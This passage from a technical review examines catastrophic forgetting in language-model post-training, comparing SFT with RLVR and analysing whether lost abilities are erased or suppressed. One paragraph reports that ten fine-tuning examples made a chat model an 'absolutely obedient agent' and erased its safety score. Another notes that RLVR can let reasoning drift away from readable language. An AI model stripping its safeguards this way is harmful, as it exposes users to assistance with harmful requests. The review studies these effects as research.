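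Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on two tasks together, with 500 pictures for each. One was ParityMNIST, with labels drawn at random from the digits of the right parity. The other was FashionMNIST, in which the network sorts pictures of clothing into ten categories. They then trained the network further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

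One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random and odd digits 1 or 5. GRPO rewarded any label of the right parity, with or without a KL penalty. The researchers tried 15 learning rates, two learning rate schedules, and one or two epochs. Counting checkpoints saved during training, they had about 500 results per method.

Networks with the same accuracy can lie at very different distances from the starting network. Suppose that the starting network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. If training leaves these probabilities alone, the divergence is zero. If it teaches the network to answer 0, with a probability of 0.96 for 0 and 0.01 for each other even digit, then

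KL(π0 ‖ π) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.96) + 0.8 log(0.2/0.01) = 2.08

Both networks always get the parity right.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against this divergence, SFT and GRPO fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two SFT labellings caused different amounts of forgetting at the same accuracy, but they also fell on a single curve.

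The fit was looser for language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noisy estimates of divergence and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. This does not show that noise caused the scatter, because the errors of any ordinary quadratic fit average zero.

ParityMNIST is also an easy case for such a law because every run used the same network, the same target task and the same single old task. The experiment shows that divergence can rank training runs by forgetting under those conditions, but not that a given divergence means the same amount of forgetting in another model or after training on another task.

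### Rival predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues compared KL(π0 ‖ π) with other measures of change on ParityMNIST. The table shows the R² of a quadratic fit for each measure.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0 ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
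| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Changes in the network's outputs predicted forgetting better than most measures of change inside the network. Even the weight measure that used old-task data did much worse than KL divergence in either direction. The direction made little difference, as KL(π ‖ π0), which GRPO's optional penalty limits, did almost as well as the proposed predictor, KL(π0 ‖ π).

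Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether sparse updates explain why RLVR preserves old skills. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights, whereas SFT changes most of them. RLVR might therefore preserve old skills by leaving most weights alone. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity came from rounding. Many developers train in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing few digits. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Reinforcement learning makes many such small updates. When the researchers repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Sparsity therefore cannot explain why the old skills survived in their experiments.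 Every method also produced full-rank weight changes, so the updates were not confined to a few directions.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another warning sign, the loss on held-out examples from the target task. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with SFT, this loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on the ARC science test fell from 66.9% to 52.3% by step 1,000, and only a further 7.1 points by step 5,000. A developer who waited for the held-out loss to rise would therefore have acted only after about two thirds of the decline in ARC accuracy.

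### Tests on other instruction-tuned models

Chen and colleagues checked the law in an appendix to *Retaining by Doing*, using the two smaller models from their main comparison. They estimated KL(π0 ‖ π) from 100 target-task examples per run. Each cell below gives the divergence, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
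| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger divergence had the larger drop in only two of six rows. Divergence distinguished GRPO from SFT but did not help to choose between SFT runs, where a developer would most need it.

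The relationship also did not hold across tasks. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and no drop, while Qwen trained with Self-SFT on MMLU had a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. Across all 18 runs, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. The rank correlation was almost the same, at 0.54, so the very large Countdown values do not explain the weak fit.

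Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) ran a second test in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, training models on documents instead of questions and answers. One experiment used 5,000 invented news passages and the other used 3,226 biomedical documents. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the average divergence per token on the training data with drops in score on IFEval and a hard set of MATH problems. In the news experiment, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. In the biomedical experiment, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55.

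Each correlation uses only six points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With so few points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight is. The experiment also included no reinforcement learning, so it could not test the contrast with reinforcement learning that divergence captured best in Chen's data. The experiment does not confirm the law on larger models, but it is too small to refute it.

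Khan and colleagues found more favourable evidence in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They report that forgetting rose steadily with KL divergence from the starting model, measured on target-task prompts. GRPO and their own method, which trains a model on answers written by its earlier checkpoints, produced little divergence and little forgetting, while the SFT variants produced much more of both. Two well-separated groups can create a strong overall trend even if divergence predicts little of the difference in forgetting within each group.

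The curve may also depend on model size. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports on models that were safety-trained with GRPO and then trained on GSM8K math problems under many settings. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, but larger models lost less. A divergence limit chosen on a small model could therefore be too strict for a large one.

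Despite these doubts, some researchers already use the divergence as a proxy for forgetting. *GFT* (2026), for example, reports the average divergence on the training data alongside benchmark scores. The benchmark scores are better evidence, because a low divergence implies little forgetting only if the law holds for that model and task.

### What an average over target prompts can miss

Training can change a model much more on other tasks than on the target task. Suppose a model puts its final answer in a box on 95% of mathematics problems and in 1% of emails. After training on mathematics, it does so on 99% of problems and in 60% of emails. For the choice of whether to use a box, KL(π0 ‖ π) is 0.04 on the mathematics problems and 0.86 on the emails. A developer who measured the divergence only on mathematics would see almost no change.

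*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that raise the reward. When models learned several tasks in a row, evolution strategies changed their output on the other tasks more than GRPO did. Yet IFEval scores ended 2.2% above the starting point with evolution strategies and 1.3% below it with GRPO. So even a large change in output on other tasks does not have to be harmful.

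A theorem in the work of Khan and colleagues helps explain both results. If scores run from 0 to 1, then

change in average score ≤ average of √( 2 KL(π ‖ π0) )

where both averages are over prompts from the *old* task. If the divergence is 0.02 on every such prompt, accuracy can change by at most 20 points. The theorem gives no limit when the divergence is known only on target prompts. It also gives only a maximum, because KL divergence counts harmless changes of wording as well as mistakes.

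In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with a variant of GRPO. The final model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model did, although it had diverged further from the starting model, even when divergence was measured on the old tasks.

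They suggest that preserving the model's internal circuits matters more than preserving its output. The final model kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the original circuit, and the SFT model kept about 52%. But they identified that circuit using chemistry questions, so the overlap does not directly show that the circuits for old tasks survived. The comparison is also a limited test of the law because it covers only one model and applies reinforcement learning on top of SFT.

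A single measure of divergence also cannot show which skills will suffer. This is a serious gap because vision-language models have had large losses on single benchmarks. How much a skill improved in earlier training may help predict its loss. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did most damage to instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that had improved most when the developers turned the base model into a chat model. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between that earlier improvement and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. These correlations are probably somewhat too high because the chat model's score is used to calculate both quantities, so a lucky score raises both the apparent improvement and the apparent loss.

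### Prediction and cause

A high learning rate can increase both divergence and forgetting, so the two may rise together even if neither causes the other. Researchers have to change divergence deliberately to find out whether it causes forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues created what they call oracle labels for ParityMNIST. For each picture, they calculated the probabilities closest to the starting network's that would give perfect accuracy, which meant removing the wrong digits and rescaling the rest. If the network gives a picture of a 4 probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 for the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a total of 0.10 for the odd digits, which are wrong here, the oracle probabilities are 0.33, 0.11, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. The researchers drew labels from these probabilities and used them for ordinary SFT.

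On ParityMNIST, SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy, and SFT on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning did as well as that model. So SFT can protect old skills as well as reinforcement learning, or better, if its labels are close enough to what the network would have answered without the training.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the labels to reduce the divergence. But it does not isolate divergence as the cause, because labels that agree with the network's existing answers also require smaller changes to its weights, which might be what protects the old task.

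Shenfeld and colleagues also found that individual training steps that changed the output on digits more tended to move the weights in a direction that made the network worse at recognising clothing. They conclude that large shifts drive forgetting, but the evidence is again a correlation. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on a new task should damage old skills.

A KL penalty is a more direct test in language models, and its results are mixed. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages. With the penalty, the drop in IFEval score shrank from 8.3 points to 2.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 14.9 to 10.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, but grew from 17.1 to 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. If divergence on the training data were the main cause of forgetting, limiting it should help more reliably, although a penalty can also fail because it is too weak to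 keep the model close to its starting point.

For now, KL divergence from the starting model is most useful for comparing runs of one model on one task, and old skills still need testing even when it is low. Joshi and colleagues still consider finding a warning sign of forgetting that needs no old-task data an open problem, but the signals they tried did not include KL divergence. Their sweeps would be a good test of it because the runs had similar gains but very different amounts of forgetting.

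## Mathematical explanations of forgetting and transfer

Even a perfect predictor of forgetting would leave open why RLVR tends to change a model less than SFT does, and why training on one task can harm or help another. Several groups have proposed explanations and proved theorems about them by replacing the language model with something much simpler, such as a choice among three answers or a pair of bell curves. Their proofs can therefore be correct and still reveal little about real models.

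### The nearest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when a model learns from its own correct answers, it moves to the nearest solution that works. Their argument begins with rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a model and throwing away the wrong ones. Let p be the model's distribution over a finite set of answers, S the set of correct answers, and p(S) their total probability. For any distribution q that produces only correct answers,

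KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) − log p(S)

Restricting p to S means removing the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. The last term is the same for every q, and the first term is zero only when q equals the restricted distribution. So of all the distributions that give only correct answers, the one that rejection sampling produces is closest to p.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, correct answer A with probability 0.3 and correct answer B with probability 0.1. Keeping only its correct samples gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, at a divergence of −log 0.4 = 0.92 from the original model. SFT on data that contain only B leads towards a model that always answers B, which is also always correct but has a much larger divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

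The theorem extends this to repeated training. Shenfeld and colleagues treat each policy-gradient update as filtering the current model's answers and then fitting the model to those that remain. They prove that this process converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π0) among the always-correct policies that the model can represent. The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also assumes that each fitting step is exact, or that the errors across all steps add up to a finite total.

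Real training takes small steps, which changes the result. In a softmax model, which turns a score for each answer into a probability, the policy gradient raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the first push is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 on A and 0.06 on B, so A pulls ahead and their ratio rises above three to one. Cheng and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, their model ends up with only the valid options that were likeliest at the start. Here that means A alone, at a divergence of 1.20, which is still much closer than B alone but is not the nearest solution. The theorem does not cover this case because the error left by each small step shrinks too slowly for the total to be finite. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model experiments, so the exception is relevant to them.

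The theorem is also about minimising KL(π ‖ π0), but the best predictor of forgetting in the image-classifier experiment was the reverse, KL(π0 ‖ π). This is infinite for any policy that never makes a mistake the starting model sometimes made, so it cannot rank perfect solutions. The mismatch probably matters little in practice, since trained models still make some mistakes. If the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.01 in the example, and A also keeps 0.01 after training on B, KL(π0 ‖ π) is 2.09 for the filtered solution and 3.25 for the other, which is the same ranking that KL(π ‖ π0) gives.

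The Self-SFT runs of Chen and colleagues pose a more serious difficulty. By the lemma, the starting model's own correct answers follow the nearest correct distribution, yet training on them often caused severe forgetting. One possible reason is that a stored answer is a single draw from that distribution. If the draw for some prompt is B, SFT pushes the model towards B alone, whereas RLVR keeps drawing new answers.

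The theorem also leaves open why staying close on the training prompts should protect skills that other prompts test.

### Two bell curves

Chen and colleagues start from a puzzle. RL with a KL penalty of weight β has an ideal target:

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r/β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. SFT on answers drawn from a target minimises KL(π\* ‖ π), while RL minimises KL(π ‖ π\*). In SFT's direction, a model pays heavily for missing any part of the target, so it spreads out. In RL's direction, it pays for producing anything outside the target, so it can settle on one part and ignore the rest. On this reasoning, RL should forget more.

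To see why it might not, they simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves at different places on a line. They measured the gain on the new task and the drop in old knowledge by how much the model overlapped with each curve. When the model was also a single bell curve, RL did forget slightly more. When the gain reached 0.9, the overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.70 with RL and 0.64 with SFT.

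The result reversed when the model had two curves, one already on the old knowledge and a spare one elsewhere. RL moved the spare curve onto the new task and left the other largely intact. SFT with a high learning rate moved probability away from the old curve, whose overlap fell by 0.12. With a low learning rate, SFT kept the old curve but failed to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues think the two-curve model is closer to a real language model, which can already do many things. That is plausible, but a language model may not have a separate, movable part for the new task, as the simulated model does.

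Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Suppose the model already represents the old and new behaviours perfectly, and training can change only w, the share of probability it gives to the old one. If the two behaviours do not overlap, the SFT objective on new data alone is

KL(new ‖ model) = log [ 1 / (1 − w) ]

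This is 0.69 when w is 0.5, 0.11 when w is 0.1, and zero when w is zero. SFT therefore reduces the old behaviour's share to zero, even though the model could represent both behaviours. They prove that the same happens for any two distinct distributions, including overlapping ones.

For RL, they minimise KL(model ‖ target) and find that the old behaviour survives. But their RL target includes the old behaviour, with share α, while the SFT data do not. The RL objective is lowest when w, the model's share of the old behaviour, equals α, so the old behaviour survives because it is part of the target. By their formulas, SFT on data from the same mixture would also settle at α, and RL aimed only at the new behaviour would have to reduce w to zero. The difference in what survives therefore comes from the choice of target, not from the direction of the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues describe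 both of their objectives as aimed at the new curve, so their simulation is evidence about how a model changes during training rather than about its final state.

RLVR's actual target gives the old behaviour only limited protection. In the formula for π\*, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to that of an unrewarded answer by e^(1/β). With β at 0.05, the weight that Chen and colleagues used, this factor is about 485 million. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide. An old way of answering a training prompt therefore survives only if it earns about as much reward as the new way.

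The same analysis gives more useful results about replaying old examples. In SFT, if 10% of the data come from the old behaviour, w settles at 10%. In RL, where the target already includes the old behaviour, replay doesn't change the best value of w but makes training more reliable. If w has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour, in which case the update reflects only the new task. Drawing 10% of the samples from the old behaviour cuts that chance below 0.1%, and reweighting the samples to correct for this keeps the average update the same.

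Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that, under RL, an old component that is already correct moves little if it lies far from the new one. For two bell curves with equal shares, the fraction of old samples that the target assigns to the new component is at most ½e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This bound is 30% at a distance of 2 and 0.6% at 6. This suggests that skills resembling the new task are most at risk, but the models in *Beyond Forgetting* forgot little when the tasks in a sequence were similar. The mixture model cannot account for this because its two components share nothing that a model could learn once and use for both.

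Their account of self-distillation has a similar gap. They prove that SDFT preserves the old behaviour if the teacher does, but the proof assumes that something keeps pulling the teacher towards the demonstrated behaviour. It doesn't cover a teacher that merely follows the student. Wang and colleagues saw a model collapse when their teacher followed the student too closely.

The mixture model's main limitation is that it has no prompts. Its old and new behaviours share one probability distribution, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A chat model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so making a correct proof more likely for one prompt doesn't take probability away from a polite email for another. If training on proofs makes emails worse, it must do so through the weights that both tasks share.

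### Style and meaning

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared weights can cause such damage even when every training answer is correct. Its model takes a question, represented as a list of numbers, and outputs one word. There are two possible meanings, each with several words that express it. The teacher always gives a word with the right meaning but uses some words more often than others.

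Suppose two numbers describe each question. If the first is positive, the right answer is "yes" or "certainly"; if it is negative, the right answer is "no" or "never". The second number reflects the topic and doesn't affect which answer is right. For each word, the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It then outputs the word with the highest score. The table shows the scores for an old question with the numbers −0.2 and 3, before and after SFT on a new task.

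| Word | Weights before | Score before | Weights after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | −0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| certainly | 1, 0 | −0.2 | 1, −0.3 | −1.1 |
| no | −1, 0 | 0.2 | −1, 0 | 0.2 |
| never | −1, 0 | 0.2 | −1, 0 | 0.2 |

The model now answers "yes" when the right answer is negative. On the new task, the topic number averaged 3, and the teacher always wrote "yes" rather than "certainly" but used "no" and "never" equally often. SFT taught the model this preference partly by linking "yes" to the topic. From a start with no preference, the average change to a word's topic weight in one update is

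(η/2) × (teacher's share for the word − 1/M) × average topic number

where η is the learning rate, M is the number of words for each meaning, and the teacher's share is how often it picks this word for that meaning. With η at 0.4, the change for "yes" is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) × 3 = 0.3. (The table leaves out the smaller changes to the first weight.)

RL gives "yes" and "certainly" the same reward, so if the model starts without a preference between them, exact policy-gradient updates never create one. Liang and colleagues prove that, for any given question, SFT and RL push the model's handling of meaning in the same direction, so the difference in forgetting comes entirely from style. If a model starts out perfect on the old task and has no style preference, it makes no errors on either task during RL, but it makes errors on both for a time during SFT. This result requires that the topic number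 does not average zero on the new task, and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other.

In simulations with eight tasks and six words per meaning, SFT produced errors at every learning rate even with updates averaged over 10,000 questions, while RL produced none with the same averaging. With only 25 questions per task, RL caused some forgetting, though less than SFT at every learning rate. Under averaged updates, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teacher had no preferences or the topic numbers averaged zero.

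This explanation fits several of the experimental findings, including the harm done by answers in an unfamiliar style. But in the theorem, the errors vanish if SFT continues for long enough with small steps, because the new task teaches the same rule for meaning as the old one. In practice, models often don't recover during SFT. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, accuracy on a science test was still falling after 5,000 steps.

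The size of the effect also depends on how the model chooses its output. In the table, "no" and "never" together still have 51% of the probability, so a model that added up the probabilities for each meaning would answer correctly. Instruction-tuned models also have style preferences. As with answers A and B, the policy gradient can strengthen whichever correct wording is already more common, so RL can change style too.

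### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues offer an account of both gains and losses on other tasks. In this account, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed library, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Each task has its own set of valid strategies. Training changes how often the model picks each strategy, and the change carries over to another task to the extent that the model represents the two tasks' prompts similarly.

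After long training with a very small KL penalty, RL provably keeps the strategies with the most support from the training tasks, in their original proportions, and removes the rest. SFT keeps only the strategies that its demonstrations supported most, so it loses valid alternatives that the teacher did not use.

Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, search 30% and estimation 20% on every task. Algebra and search are valid strategies on the training task, but estimation is not. The table shows how often the model picks a valid strategy, assuming the prompts overlap positively and every SFT demonstration uses algebra.

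| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task (algebra or search) | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Another task that needs search | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Another task that needs estimation | 20% | 0% | 0% |

RL improves performance on the search task without training on it, because the model stops using estimation and uses search more often. The same change ruins its performance on the estimation task. SFT ruins performance on both tasks. On a task that needs algebra, however, SFT would raise the success rate from 50% to 100%, while RL would raise it to 62.5%. SFT can therefore transfer better than RL when the teacher happens to use the strategy that another task needs.

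The gain on the search task requires a KL penalty of some size, however small. Without one, RL would eventually make the model put all its probability on algebra, the most likely valid strategy, and performance on the search task would also fall to zero. Real training stops long before this limit, so the penalty may matter much less in practice.

Stopping earlier also limits the losses. For a single training prompt x and another prompt x′, the theorem gives the probability of strategy z during training as

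π(z|x′) ∝ π0(z|x′) × [ π(z|x) / π0(z|x) ]^c

where c measures the overlap between the two prompts. Suppose training has cut estimation from 20% to 1% on x while keeping algebra and search in proportion. With an overlap of 1, estimation also falls to 1% on x′. With an overlap of 0.1, it falls only to 15%. If c is zero, nothing changes, and if it is negative, the effect reverses. After unlimited training, by contrast, any positive overlap has the same drastic effect as a large one.

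There is some direct evidence that RL narrows the range of strategies a model uses. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after GRPO training on mathematics, using 240 questions and 16 responses per question from each model. A language model sorted the responses by strategy, and the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, while the trained model used binary search every time.

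However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. This could still fit the idea of a fixed library, since a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Training may also have created new strategies. The analysis did not cover Gemma, the instruction-tuned model that declined on many other tasks after the same training.

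Developers cannot yet use the theorems to predict which skills a model will lose, because nobody has a list of a language model's strategies or knows which ones are acceptable for each task. The proofs also assume that the model's internal representation of prompts stays fixed. The prediction about overall scores also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the other task, so it doesn't account for damage to the skill itself.

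### How far RLVR can move a model

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding correct answers does not by itself guarantee that RLVR will lead to the nearest solution, the one that changes the model no more than necessary. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, they define language drift as KL(human language ‖ π), averaged over prompts, and prove that it has no upper limit under RLVR but has a finite one under SFT.

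In RL, the reward checks only the final answer, so drift in the reasoning can keep growing while the final answers stay just as accurate. Suppose people write ordinary reasoning 90% of the time and use odd notation otherwise. If a model gives ordinary reasoning a probability of one in a thousand, its drift is 5.9, and at one in a million it is 12.1. In SFT, the reasoning is part of the training data, so abandoning it raises the loss. If 90% of the training answers use ordinary reasoning and the loss starts at 2, the probability of ordinary reasoning cannot fall below about 11% without pushing the loss above its starting value.

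These theorems show only what is possible. For Sullivan and Koller, any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls counts as an RLVR run, even one that no real algorithm would follow. They point out that a particular SFT run could drift further than a particular RLVR run. Drift from human language, divergence from the starting model, and failure at other tasks are also three different things.

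So the result does not contradict the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, which describes where policy-gradient training ends up under ideal conditions, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion depends on those conditions. A reward for correct answers does not rule out solutions far from the starting model, and only the way training searches for a solution keeps the model from reaching them.

Sullivan and Koller suggest that reinforcement learning's search stays close to the starting model when that model can already do the task, and moves further away when it has to discover something new. They trained three small base models on school mathematics with both RLVR and SFT, then had other models guess each final answer from part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question. Before training, the Llama and Gemma models solved 8% and 3% of the problems, respectively. Their reasoning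 was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, even at similar accuracy. Qwen solved about 61% before training, counting answers it gave before running on into new questions, and its reasoning was about equally easy to follow after either method.

This fits their suggestion, but three models differ in too many ways to confirm it. The comparison is also between RLVR and SFT, without the starting model, so SFT on clear worked solutions may have made the reasoning easier to follow, rather than RLVR making it harder.

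The lemma about rejection sampling gives a firmer reason to expect less protection on hard tasks, because even the nearest always-correct solution is far from the starting model. Its divergence from that model is −log p(S), where p(S) is the probability that the starting model answers correctly. The divergence is 0.92 if the model is correct 40% of the time and 4.6 if it is correct 1% of the time.

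## Whether lost abilities are erased or suppressed

When a model's score falls, training may have erased the ability or only suppressed it. The model must learn an erased ability again from data, while a different prompt, more attempts or a short round of training may bring back a suppressed one. Suppressed abilities are therefore much easier to restore. The difference also matters for safety, because a harmful ability that training has only suppressed can return in the same ways.

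Researchers test for suppression by trying to restore the ability. The test works only if the restoring step could not have taught the ability to a model that lacked it. Otherwise, the model may have relearned the ability, and a recovered score is not evidence of suppression.

### Different prompts

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) ran an early test using only prompts in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt sets, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. They changed prompts to look less like that data while still requiring the same ability, for example by translating them from English into another language. This brought back some of the lost abilities. Translating a prompt doesn't teach the model how to do the task, so these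 abilities must have survived fine-tuning.

Newer results on response length fit this account, though they don't test it directly. Shi and colleagues examined 60 models they had trained on new facts in various ways. On questions the starting model had answered correctly, the trained models failed less than 20% of the time when their response length changed by no more than a quarter, and far more often when the response was much shorter or longer. This suggests that a habit of answering briefly hid abilities the models still had. To confirm this, researchers would have to prompt the models for longer answers and check whether their scores recover.

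### Brief retraining

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which retraining could not reteach the facts a model seemed to have lost. The researchers trained a new language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

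To find out whether the old facts had survived, they retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining half contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. Accuracy on the tested half was nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps of the new training, and still 96% for copies taken at the end. The model still held almost all the facts but had mostly stopped retrieving them when asked.

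Their experiment on a chat model is less convincing. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%. But the safety test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also have scored well.

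### Forgetting that reverses itself

Training on new facts can partly restore old ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two sets of biographies, A and B, whose questions had different lists of possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed early, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though A never reappeared in training. After that, it slowly declined.

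They trace the collapse to a shift that all the facts in A share. Suppose a model's scores for the possible answers to an old question are 9 for Boston, which is correct, 4 for Chicago and 3 for Tokyo, and that only Tokyo appears among the new answers. If training adds 8 points to every new answer, Tokyo scores 11 and becomes the model's answer. Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the fact has not been erased, and subtracting the 8 points restores the right answer. If training instead pushes Boston's score below Chicago's, subtracting a shared shift cannot restore the right answer.

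When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A model can therefore suppress many facts quickly while slowly erasing a few. A higher learning rate deepened the collapse, so some of the damage that Joshi and colleagues attribute to large steps may be suppression. Smaller steps would still help, because suppressed abilities seem missing to users.

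The collapse also occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a base model trained on ordinary text. Recall of real-world facts recovered on its own when the new facts were random details about invented people, but never when they were the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift remains useful in the second case, because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so training does not reverse it.

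Removing the strongest component of the change to each weight matrix still restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest component also makes the overall change smaller, which the random control does not, and it made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an ordinarily trained model that knew the new facts equally well.

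### Reinforcement learning after SFT

A later training stage can also repair damage from SFT, as Thede and colleagues found with DPO. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied this with reinforcement learning in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of GRPO that learns a separate estimate of the expected reward.

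The main task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. Two other tasks were changed in a similar way. Models trained to give compass directions had to say "left" or "right" in the test, and models trained to find the rank of a matrix had to find a determinant.

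In the card game, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at SFT checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen, then declined. Accuracy under the training rule kept rising and loss on held-out problems using that rule kept falling, so a developer tracking only those two measures would have missed the decline. Reinforcement learning from the last SFT checkpoint recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it did not beat SFT's earlier peak on any of the three tasks.

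Recovery also depended on when reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning helped the Llama model only when it started from SFT checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Jin and colleagues explain that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from.

The results support the conclusion that reinforcement learning restored what SFT had lost and did not go beyond it, at least in these runs. The comparison somewhat disadvantages reinforcement learning, because SFT's peak is the best of many checkpoints. Each score is based on 234 problems, so at 17% accuracy, about the level Llama had reached by checkpoint 100, the sampling error is around 2.5 points, and chance probably inflated the highest score.

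The experiment is weaker evidence about a chat model's old skills. Jin and colleagues measure the loss of ability from its peak during SFT, not from the starting model. At checkpoint 10, Llama solved none of the problems under the changed rule, and most of its steps were in an invalid format. So SFT first brought out the ability that it later damaged. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the model better arithmetic, which would help under either rule.

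To find what had changed inside the models, Jin and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the matrix acts along them. Training changed the singular values in the examined matrices by no more than 0.005, and resetting them to earlier values hardly affected accuracy. Resetting the directions had a much larger effect. In the Llama model, resetting the strongest 768 directions to their state at SFT's peak recovered accuracy under the changed rule, while the effect in Qwen was smaller.

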